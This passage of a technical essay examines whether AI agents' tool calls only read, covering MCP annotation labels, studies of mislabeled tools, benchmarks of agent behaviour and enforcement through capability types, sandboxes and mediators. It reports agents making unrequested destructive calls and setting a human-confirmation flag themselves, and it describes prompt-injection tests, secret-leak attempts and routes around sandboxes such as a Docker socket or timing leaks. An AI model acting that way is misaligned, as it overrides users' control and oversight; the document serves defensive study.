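This rule was a compromise. When the project reviewed the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what a client could do with a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title. The project decided to call all annotations hints and let clients choose how much weight to give them.

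A client could act on an untrusted server's warnings and ignore its reassurances, since a malicious server gains by labeling a deletion tool as read-only but gains little by labeling a harmless tool as destructive. This would help only a client that would otherwise have let the call through. A client that follows the cautious defaults already treats an unlabeled tool as destructive, so Hosmer's position reduces its safety very little.

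A trusted developer's labels can also be wrong, because even an honest developer may not know everything the code does or may classify borderline cases differently. When two people and two language models independently labeled the functions in *CAREFUL-Bench*, all four agreed on only 38 of the 49 functions that change something. They disagreed over whether it is destructive to file a support ticket, which reaches other people, or to overwrite a file.

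A fixed label also can't be right for every call. A page-fetching tool is read-only at almost any address, but it deletes the budget page if the agent gives it the wiki's delete link. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, adopted in April 2026, set up a group to consider, among other questions, labels that change between calls. It also lists a draft proposal for checks before a call. A label for each call could distinguish the delete link from an ordinary address, but only if the server could determine what the link does.

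In practice most software ignores the destructive label. Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source programs that can call MCP tools, of which 25 were finished applications and 16 were kits for building agents. By default:

- 32 ran an ordinary MCP call without asking anyone, including 16 of the 25 applications.
- 7 asked before ordinary calls, though one of them, Visual Studio Code, skipped tools labeled read-only.
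- Codex CLI decided from the labels.
- Qwen Code had a language model decide.

A destructive label made no difference in the 39 programs other than Codex CLI and Qwen Code. Some server developers nevertheless assume that it does. For example, a server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default because its developers expect the client to ask for one.

### How many tools have labels

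In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) counted the labels on tools from the official MCP registry. They copied the registry on July 27, 2026, then contacted all 9,234 servers with a remote address and requested each server's list of tools, without calling any of the tools. Of these servers, 4,838 listed at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools.

One publisher supplied 44,227 of the tools, or 45.0%, and set all four hints on every one. The results look quite different without it.

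| Share of tools | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| Labeled destructive, where the label applies | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The second column is a better guide to what developers in general do, because the first mostly reflects one publisher's template. Even in the second column, a label may come from a template rather than from someone's judgment about the tool.

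Labels may be even rarer on popular servers. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools (17.5%) from 100 popular GitHub projects. It also found that 65% of tool descriptions gave only the tool's basic function. The two samples differ in kind and date, so the gap between them doesn't show a trend.

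These counts measure what developers declare about their tools, which may differ from what the tools do. If two tools both carry readOnlyHint and one of them deletes each record after returning it, the census counts both as read-only, because they have the same label in the lists that servers send. An unlabeled tool isn't necessarily dangerous and may well be an ordinary search. The 47.2% figure shows how often a client has to fall back on the defaults, but it doesn't measure how often a label is false.

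Yao and colleagues examined code, so they come closer to measuring false labels. About 5% of the destructive tools in their sample had no confirmation of their own and were labeled read-only or non-destructive. The figure rises to at least 10.6% when tools that their program failed to flag are included. Some of these cases may reflect disagreement over what counts as destructive, since the language models that classified the tools sometimes included reversible actions. The figures also don't measure what share of read-only labels are wrong, which an agent would need to judge whether to trust one.

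### Descriptions compared with code

Agents also rely on tool descriptions, which Shi and colleagues checked against code on a large scale. They call a tool inconsistent if its code has a side effect that the description doesn't declare, or if the code's functions don't exactly match the described ones. Declaring a side effect that the code never has doesn't make a tool inconsistent.

One real tool was described as running SQL queries "safely" on a database of salaries, but it ran any SQL it received and committed the changes. Another, described as converting local PDF files, uploaded each file to an outside service. An agent that planned to look up a salary or read a contract could easily treat either call as read-only.

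Their detector, DCIChecker, works as follows:

1. It finds each tool and its description in the server's source code.
2. It collects the function behind the tool, the functions that this one calls, up to three levels deep, and sensitive operations such as network requests.
3. It asks a language model whether the description is consistent with the code, and separately asks whether it is inconsistent.
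4. If the two answers differ, it asks the model to compare the reasons and decide.

DCIChecker analyzed 17,030 tools from servers written in Python and flagged 1,907 of them, or 11.2%. Undeclared side effects were the main problem in about 473 of the flagged tools (24.8%), or 2.8% of all those analyzed. More of the flagged tools probably had undeclared side effects, because Shi and colleagues counted each tool only under its main problem, and a tool can have several. The most common problem was a description of functions the code didn't have.

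This is better evidence about behavior than the census, but DCIChecker analyzes code without running it. The 2.8% also covers tools of every kind, so it doesn't measure the share of tools that appear to be read-only but have side effects.

### What the detector's errors do to the estimate

To test the detector, Shi and colleagues checked 400 of its verdicts by hand.

| | Actually inconsistent | Actually consistent | Total |
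|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 192 | 8 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 195 | 200 |

They report that the detector finds 97.5% of inconsistent tools (192 of 197) and that 96% of its flags are correct (192 of 200).

About half the tools in this test were inconsistent, compared with roughly a tenth in the full data. A difference like that can badly distort an estimate, because false alarms multiply when most tools are consistent. Suppose that the detector flags 97.5% of all inconsistent tools and 3.9% of all consistent ones (8 of 203). If s is the true share of inconsistent tools, then

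0.975s + 0.039(1 − s) = 0.112, so s ≈ 7.8%.

On these assumptions, about a third of the 1,907 flags would be false alarms.

But the assumptions don't fit the way Shi and colleagues drew the sample. They took 200 tools that the detector had flagged and 200 that it hadn't, so the table gives reliable error rates for each of those groups, not for consistent and inconsistent tools in general. Among flagged tools, 4% were consistent. Among unflagged tools, 2.5% were inconsistent. If the selection within each group was random and the human checks were right, these rates apply to the full data:

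- Flagged and inconsistent: 1,907 × 0.96 ≈ 1,831
- Not flagged but inconsistent: 15,123 × 0.025 ≈ 378
- True share: (1,831 + 378) / 17,030 ≈ 13.0%

So the true share is probably somewhat higher than 11.2%. The 97.5% figure, however, doesn't carry over to the full data, where the detector finds about 1,831 of 2,209 inconsistent tools, or 83%. The unflagged group is almost eight times as large as the flagged one, so even a low rate of misses adds up.

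The estimate of misses is based on only five tools. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.5% is about 0.8% to 5.7%, which would put the true share between 11.5% and 16%. Shi and colleagues break down the detector's errors by type only for examples they made themselves, so the calculation can't show how many undeclared side effects it missed in real tools.

### Whether models choose the safer call

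Some developers have a language model judge each call. The tests of DCIChecker suggest that the wording of the question matters a good deal. When Shi and colleagues asked the model only whether each description was consistent with the code, it found 47% of the inconsistent tools among the 400. When they asked only whether it was inconsistent, the model found all of them, but about 21% of its flags were wrong. A developer who has a model approve an agent's calls can likewise shift its errors between missed problems and false alarms by rewording the question. That model usually has less information, because it sees the description without the code.

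Kovalenko and Redchych tested whether agents make destructive calls that nobody requested. They used 128 functions from a popular benchmark's simulated services, including a file system, a messaging service and a travel agency. They identified the functions that write by running each one from many starting states and comparing the state before and after. The models then worked through 800 conversations, and the researchers counted any destructive call that went beyond a reference solution. The table shows results for three models on the 200 conversations in the basic category. Under the stricter score, a conversation also fails if it contains an unrequested destructive call or a duplicated write.

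| Model | Official score | Stricter score | Unrequested destructive calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0% | 62.5% | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5% | 69.0% | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0% | 54.5% | 24 |

The model that ranked first on the official score ranked below Sonnet on the stricter one. Several models did worse when a function they needed was missing, because they used a destructive function in its place. One small model, xLAM-2-3B, made 129 unrequested destructive calls in 200 such conversations.

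The models also seldom asked for permission, even when a scripted user was ready to answer. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call, no model completed more than six with the user's confirmation for every such call. The unrequested calls are stronger evidence of poor judgment, because in these conversations the user had already requested the actions and might have found a second question annoying.

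An agent may also answer a confirmation meant for a person. Yao and colleagues tested ordinary deletion tasks on a server that deleted a note only if the call included a confirmation flag. In five different agent programs, the model set the flag itself.

Labels made no measurable difference to the models' choices. Kovalenko and Redchych added MCP's hints to the function descriptions for eight models but didn't tell the models to use them. Unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three models and rose for five. An explicit instruction might have helped, but they didn't test one. For now, labels are more useful to software that blocks or allows calls than to models that only read them.

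Most of the models in these tests were small, and the budget didn't cover Anthropic's largest, so the rates may not apply to the best current agents. The benchmark also mainly tests whether models avoid write calls, which are often recognizable by name. It provides little evidence of whether a model would foresee the side effects of a read. Kovalenko and Redchych even left the hidden flight-price record out of their comparison, so get_flight_cost counts as a read. There is less evidence on foresight, but in the simulated Microsoft security notice from 2025, the agent recognized that the link was dangerous only after opening it.

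### The costs of the two errors

Asking for approval on more calls catches more harmful ones but also interrupts more harmless ones. Yao and colleagues paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of the 25 applications. By default, 60.7% of the pairs would run with no enforced human approval. If every application asked about any tool not labeled read-only or non-destructive, this would fall to 5.4%, but the share of harmless tools that trigger a question would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. The researchers' program had wrongly flagged these harmless tools, so they looked more suspicious than most.

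Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, 10 of them destructive, and that calls follow the same percentages as the pairs.

| | Current defaults | Asking unless labeled safe |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive calls without approval | about 6 | about 0.5 |
| Questions about harmless calls | about 322 | about 818 |

The stricter rule sends between five and six more destructive calls to a person for review, but this requires almost 500 extra questions, or about 90 for each such call. It also doesn't catch a harmful read labeled read-only, because the rule allows that call without review.

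A question is worth asking if

p × r × L > c,

where p is the chance that the call is harmful, r is the chance that the user notices, L is the loss and c is the cost of the interruption. Suppose that one call in 1,000 deletes a page that takes five hours to rewrite, and that answering a question takes 10 seconds. If the user always notices, each question saves 18 seconds on average, so it is worth asking. If the user notices only half the time, it saves 9 seconds, and the user would be better off without it.

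A person who has approved 800 harmless calls is unlikely to read the next one carefully, and may choose "always allow". Because of this approval fatigue, asking about harmless calls makes the questions about harmful ones less effective. Yao and colleagues measured only whether a prompt exists, so their figures can't show how soon this fatigue sets in. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, developers of autonomous agents already regard confirmations as friction and prefer to isolate the agent, while companies adopting MCP want more labels.

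Even an attentive user may not notice that a read has a side effect, because the approval prompt usually shows the same name and description that misled the agent. Developers should therefore make each prompt more informative before adding more prompts, for example by showing the full address that a tool will fetch.

Agents could also ask about servers rather than individual calls. In the data from Shi and colleagues, 183 servers, about 8% of the total, accounted for 60% of the inconsistent tools. Someone who checked a server's code before installing it could avoid many bad tools with one decision, and the user would have fewer prompts to read. The check would need repeating whenever the developer changed the code, since an update can make an accurate description false.

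## Guaranteeing that a tool only reads

A label such as MCP's readOnlyHint records whether a developer believes a tool only reads, but it can't stop the tool from making changes. A guarantee requires a mechanism that enforces the restriction. A programming language can reject code that might have a forbidden side effect before running it, and an operating system or remote service can block the effect when the code attempts it.

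### Pure functions, effect systems and capabilities

A pure function computes a result from its inputs and does nothing else. Counting the words in a text is pure, but saving the count to a file is not. Reading the text from a file is also impure, because the result then depends on what the file contains at the time.

In many languages each function has a type, which describes its inputs and its result. A compiler, the program that prepares code to run, checks that the code respects these types. An effect system is a part of the type system that also tracks which side effects code may have. Haskell, a language built around pure functions, does something similar with a marker called IO:

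```haskell
countWords :: String -> Int
readFile   :: FilePath -> IO String
writeFile  :: FilePath -> String -> IO ()
```

In Haskell, the type of countWords shows that it takes a text and returns a whole number. Because the type lacks the IO marker, a reader can tell without looking at the code that the function can't write a file or send anything over a network. Haskell deliberately includes a way around this restriction, but careful projects forbid it.

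The marker covers both reading and writing, though. A preview needs IO to look anything up, but allowing IO would also allow deletions. Koka, a research language from Microsoft, has types that name each effect separately, such as printing to the screen, failing with an error or possibly running forever.

Object-capability languages, such as E and the Java subset Joe-E, control effects by controlling references. A capability is an unforgeable reference that a program must hold to use a resource. Code can't open a file just by knowing its name, because another part of the program has to give it an object that represents the file. A developer can therefore restrict a tool to reading by giving it an object that has only reading methods. For the wiki in the earlier example, that object might have a single method that returns a page's text.

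E and Joe-E enforce this while the program runs, so a function's type doesn't show which capabilities it holds. Scala 3, a general-purpose language, has an experimental feature called capture checking that adds this information. Scala's *Tracked Capabilities Overview* explains the notation:

| Type | What a function of this type may use |
|---|---|
| `String -> Int` | no capabilities, so the function is pure |
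| `String ->{log} Int` | only the capability called `log` |
| `String => Int` | any capability |

The set in braces is an upper limit. A function with only `log` in its type might never write to the log, but it can't use anything else. If a preview P lists every effect that the types permit, it therefore includes every effect in A that the language tracks. Such a preview is vaguer, though, because a type that permits changes to a folder doesn't show which file will change.

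For data in memory, Scala also separates reading from writing:

```scala
def copy[T](from: Buffer[T], to: Buffer[T]^): Unit
```

The `^` marks the buffer that the function may change. On a buffer without the `^`, the function can call only methods that don't change it. A programmer can see from this one line that `copy` may change `to` but not `from`.

### How TACIT restricts an agent's code

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, apply capture checking to AI agents. Their system, TACIT, works as follows:

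1. The agent writes a short Scala program instead of calling tools one at a time, and submits it through MCP.
2. The compiler checks the program in "safe mode", a restricted form of Scala without the features that could hide a capability.
3. If the program passes, TACIT runs it. Otherwise the agent gets the error message and can try again.
4. While running, the program can reach files, websites and other programs only through TACIT's library, which grants capabilities limited to one folder, a list of sites or a list of commands.

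Each capability lasts for one block of code. The compiler rejects a program that would keep a capability after the block ends, for example by storing it inside a function that the block returns.

TACIT uses purity mainly to protect confidential data. "Local purity" means that a chosen part of a program has no side effects, even if the rest does. TACIT puts the contents of sensitive files in a container called `Classified`. A program can work on the contents only by passing a function to the container's `map` method, which accepts only pure functions and puts the result in another container. If the program prints a container, the agent gets asterisks, while the user sees the real text on a separate channel.

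The compiler accepts this program, which measures the length of a secret key:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/project") {
  val key = readClassified("/project/secrets/key.txt")
  key.map(text => text.length)
}
```

The function passed to `map` uses only its input, so it has the pure type `String -> Int`. The length it returns stays in a container that the agent can pass on but not open.

The next program tries to copy the key into an ordinary file, where the agent could read it:

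```scala
requestFileSystem("/project") {
  val key = readClassified("/project/secrets/key.txt")
  val notes = access("/project/notes.txt")
  key.map(text => notes.write(text))
}
```

Here the function uses `notes`, a capability for a file, so its type is `String ->{notes} Unit`, where `Unit` means that it returns no useful value. The `map` method requires a function with no capabilities, so the compiler rejects the program before any of it runs, including the part that reads the key.

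Some work on confidential text, such as summarizing a contract, needs a language model. TACIT lets the program send the text to a separate model that the user trusts, and the program gets the summary back in a container. The agent's own model, which may run on an outside company's servers, never receives the text.

### What the TACIT experiments tested

To test for leaks, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a small software project with a folder of secrets, including API keys and confidential documents. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials, and added 11 malicious requests from the user. Five of these asked for secrets directly, and six used a pretext, such as an administrator's emergency. They ran each agent through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in containers and once with them as ordinary text. The table shows how many trials put a secret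 in the agent's output.

| | Containers, either model | Ordinary text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ordinary text, MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 tasks with an injection | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 11 malicious requests | 0 | 2 | 8 |

Without containers, only 13 of the 262 trials leaked anything, so most of the trials couldn't show a difference. The better reason to trust the zeros is that the compiler applies the same rule whatever the model intends.

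The containers didn't prevent useful work. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with them and 83.3% without, and MiniMax completed 90.0% with them and 88.3% without. Sonnet's improvement may be an artifact, because the model often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

Odersky and colleagues also used AgentDojo, the test environment for prompt injection, with two other models. Attackers succeeded in 1 of 1,926 trials, and that case was debatable. The agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted a planted review recommending another, which AgentDojo counted as a success. The loss of usefulness varied. Odersky and colleagues call TACIT's results comparable with those of CaMeL, an earlier defense that tracks data while a program runs. But with OpenAI's o4-mini, TACIT completed 52.9% of the office tasks and CaMeL 81.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed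 64.3% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1.4%.

The models had little trouble writing Scala. On simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real programming problems, MiniMax fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

The leak tests cover only one kind of side effect, revealing information. They don't show that TACIT can keep a read from changing something, and its library isn't designed for that. One file capability covers reading, writing and deleting, and one network capability covers GET and POST. In the airline tests, the functions for looking up and canceling a reservation both take a reservation number and return a reservation, so their signatures differ only in name. A developer could split these capabilities into read and write versions. This looks feasible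 because the shared part of the system is only about 1,000 lines of Scala, but someone would have to correctly identify which functions only read.

### LACUNA checks the whole action first

Several of the same researchers developed a related system in May 2026, described in *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It lets a running program request code from a model at the point where the program needs a result. The program specifies the result's type, and the compiler checks the model's code against the surrounding program before any of that code runs.

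Suppose an account balance is 100, and the program requests code that subtracts 50 and returns the new balance as a number. The model writes one line that subtracts 50 and a second that returns the text "remaining: 50", which has the wrong type. The compiler rejects both lines, so the balance is still 100 when the model tries again. A system that found the mistake only when it ran the second line would already have subtracted the 50.

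This also protects resources that a read uses up, because a rejected attempt never collects a queue message or uses a token. But it covers only mistakes the compiler can find.

Zhao and colleagues found that the compiler rejected 8.6% of the code that DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote for 830 difficult research questions. On 392 customer service tasks, the same model solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. That is a substantial loss, though Zhao and colleagues describe the results as "on par". A weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% with ordinary tool calls, and the compiler rejected 89% of its code for one group of tasks. Both models ran with their reasoning turned off, so stronger settings might narrow the gap.

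In AgentDojo, attackers succeeded in 8 of 1,898 trials against LACUNA. Zhao and colleagues explain that the check can't block an attacker who gets the agent to misuse a capability its task needs. For example, if a task includes sending email, a message to the wrong person has the same type as a message to the right one. The same limit applies to reads, because fetching the wiki's budget page has the same type as fetching its delete link.

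### What the compiler takes on trust

A type describes the code on the agent's side of a connection. Suppose TACIT lets an agent contact only the company wiki, and the agent's program sends a GET to /budget?do=delete. The compiler accepts the program because it holds the capability to contact the wiki, and the wiki deletes the page. A library function that accepted only page names and built the addresses itself would prevent this deletion, but the wiki could still count the visit or notify the page's owner.

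The compiler also relies on what library developers declare. Scala has ways around capture checking, including a cast that removes capabilities from a type. Safe mode bans them from the agent's code, but library developers may use them in code they mark `@assumeSafe`. Scala's *Safe Mode* makes those developers responsible for verifying that the code is safe. Mazur, in *Scala 3.8.3 is now available!*, gives an example in which a restricted program can't print to the screen directly but can call a marked function that prints. This is intentional, since restricted programs need some approved way to act, but a wrong mark would lead the compiler to accept unsafe code, just as a wrong readOnlyHint misleads an agent. With Scala, though, a reviewer has to check only the marked code, not every program that calls it.

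In TACIT's library, for example, a pure function is allowed to query the trusted model, although doing so sends text to another program and may cost money. The function's data stays confidential only if the service behind the model keeps it confidential.

The check doesn't cover programs written in other languages. Odersky and colleagues advise allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox. Their examples of safe commands, "git diff" and the build tool sbt, are poor ones for a project from a stranger. "git diff", like "git status", can start programs named in the project's Git settings, and sbt runs the project's own build code.

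An agent could also bypass TACIT by using its ordinary tools, so the project's GitHub page, lampepfl's *TACIT*, recommends disabling the agent's built-in tools for files, commands and the web. According to the page, TACIT still enforced safe mode by searching programs for forbidden patterns, but a switch to the compiler's own safe mode was planned. Like a list of dangerous Git settings, such a search is likely to miss something.

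Finally, purity usually doesn't cover time, memory or cost. A pure function can run for hours or exhaust the computer's memory, and its type won't show it. Koka's types can show that a function might never finish, but not that it will take a long time.

Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that a function could also leak one bit of a secret by running slowly if the bit is 1 and quickly if it is 0. An agent that could time these runs accurately would need about 20 calls to learn a six-digit login code.

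### Limits set outside the program

Operating systems and services can block an effect without examining the program's code, so their limits also work for tools that nobody will rewrite in Scala.

A service rejects changes requested with a read-only credential. If the agent had explored the wiki through an account without permission to delete pages, the wiki would have rejected the request from the delete link, as long as it checks permissions for GET requests too. The agent still has to delete "old-notes" eventually, so its software could keep a second credential that allows deletion and use it only after the user approves the plan.

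A read-only credential stops only what the service treats as a change. It does little about the other kinds of effect:

- Revealing: the service still logs the visit, and a document's owner may still see the reader's name.
- Using up: an account that can receive queue messages but not delete them can still push orders into a dead-letter queue.
- Burdening: a database account limited to SELECT can still hold up a website.
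- Executing code: the credential doesn't affect programs that run on the user's own computer.

A read-only file system makes the operating system refuse every change to its files, whichever program attempts it. It also prevents reads from updating access times and keeps programs from filling that disk. It doesn't stop a program from running or from sending a file's contents elsewhere. Programs on the same machine can also still exchange messages through sockets in the file system. If an agent can reach the socket that controls Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, it can use that socket to start a container with permission to write.

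Some tools need to write temporary files even to look up information. Developers can give them a scratch folder and delete it afterward, though this loses anything the tool needed to keep, such as a renewed login token.

A system-call filter works at a lower level, on the requests programs make to the operating system to open files, contact other computers or start programs. On Linux, seccomp can block chosen system calls. Blocking the call that starts programs would stop Git from launching an attacker's file monitor, but it would also stop Git from starting helpers it needs. It wouldn't stop pytest from running the code in a test file, because Python loads that code into a program that is already running. Seccomp also can't read the file name in a request to open a file, so it is better at blocking a type of action than at protecting a particular file.

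Network limits restrict which computers a program can contact. Cutting off the network completely stops the program from revealing data to outside servers and from changing, using up or burdening anything on them. But most agents need some network access, and an allowed site can still delete a page in response to a GET request. Network limits also don't stop code already on the machine from running and changing local files.

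None of these limits tracks data from one permitted action to another. Odersky and colleagues describe an agent that is allowed to read a private file and to contact the company that runs its model. Together, these two actions send the file to that company. TACIT's containers stop this, which is a good reason to combine them with a sandbox. To limit burdens, developers also need timeouts, spending caps and quotas for memory and processing.

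### Checking effects as they happen

A permission that allows a correct action also allows a wrong one of the same type. *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes comparing each effect with the request that led to it. The paper covers device drivers, the programs that operate hardware such as disks, and assumes that a possibly malicious AI wrote the driver.

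The driver may only propose commands. A trusted program called a mediator holds the original request and is the only one that can operate the device. Suppose the operating system requests a write to disk blocks 100 to 107, and the driver proposes writing the same data from block 200 onward. A permission check would allow this because the driver may write to either place. The mediator compares the proposed block number with the requested one and rejects the command before the disk receives it. EffectMatch makes its comparison only after the code has run.

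Hu and colleagues list six conditions for such a mediator to work:

- Each effect shows which operation it belongs to.
- The mediator can see all the information that the rules depend on.
- It can group the effects of one operation and put them in order.
- Every outside change passes through it.
- Each command has a known list of possible outcomes.
- The program explicitly requests that a change survive a crash, so the mediator can check that it will.

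A mediator on the agent's computer couldn't meet these conditions for an unfamiliar wiki. A GET request doesn't reliably show whether it will delete something, and the deletion happens on the wiki's server, which the mediator doesn't control.

The wiki's developers could put the same kind of check in front of their own database. For a GET request, the mediator would refuse any proposal to delete a page. A simpler version would handle every GET through a database account that can only read, with a separate account for writing access logs and visit counts. HTTP defines GET as read-only, and either design would stop a GET from deleting a page even if a developer attached a deletion to a link by mistake. But an agent's developer can't impose these designs on other people's sites.

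The proposal has other gaps. The mediator enforces any mistake in its specification, doesn't prevent leaks through timing, and can't make a driver do its work. Hu and colleagues offer a design without an implementation or measurements, so it is unclear how much the checks would slow a system down.

### Which guarantee stops which effect

The table assumes that each measure works as intended and is the only one the developer uses. "No" means that the measure doesn't stop that kind of effect.

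| Measure | Changing | Revealing | Using up | Burdening | Executing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure function, with a trusted library | stops it | stops it, except through timing | stops it | no | stops the function from starting other programs |
| Tracked capabilities | only on granted resources | only to granted sites and programs | only granted resources | no | only granted commands, which may start others |
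| Read-only credential | stops what the service treats as a change | no | only if the service treats it as a change | no | no |
| Read-only file system | stops changes to its files | no | stops reads that alter or delete its files | only keeps programs from filling that disk | no |
| System-call filter | stops changes that need a blocked call | stops it if the filter blocks all communication | only if it needs a blocked call | no | stops new programs, but not code loaded into a running one |
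| Network limits | stops changes on blocked sites | stops disclosure to blocked sites | protects blocked sites | protects blocked sites | no |
| Mediator | stops changes that pass through it and break its rules | the same, except through timing | the same | only with added budgets | only if starting a program has to pass through it |
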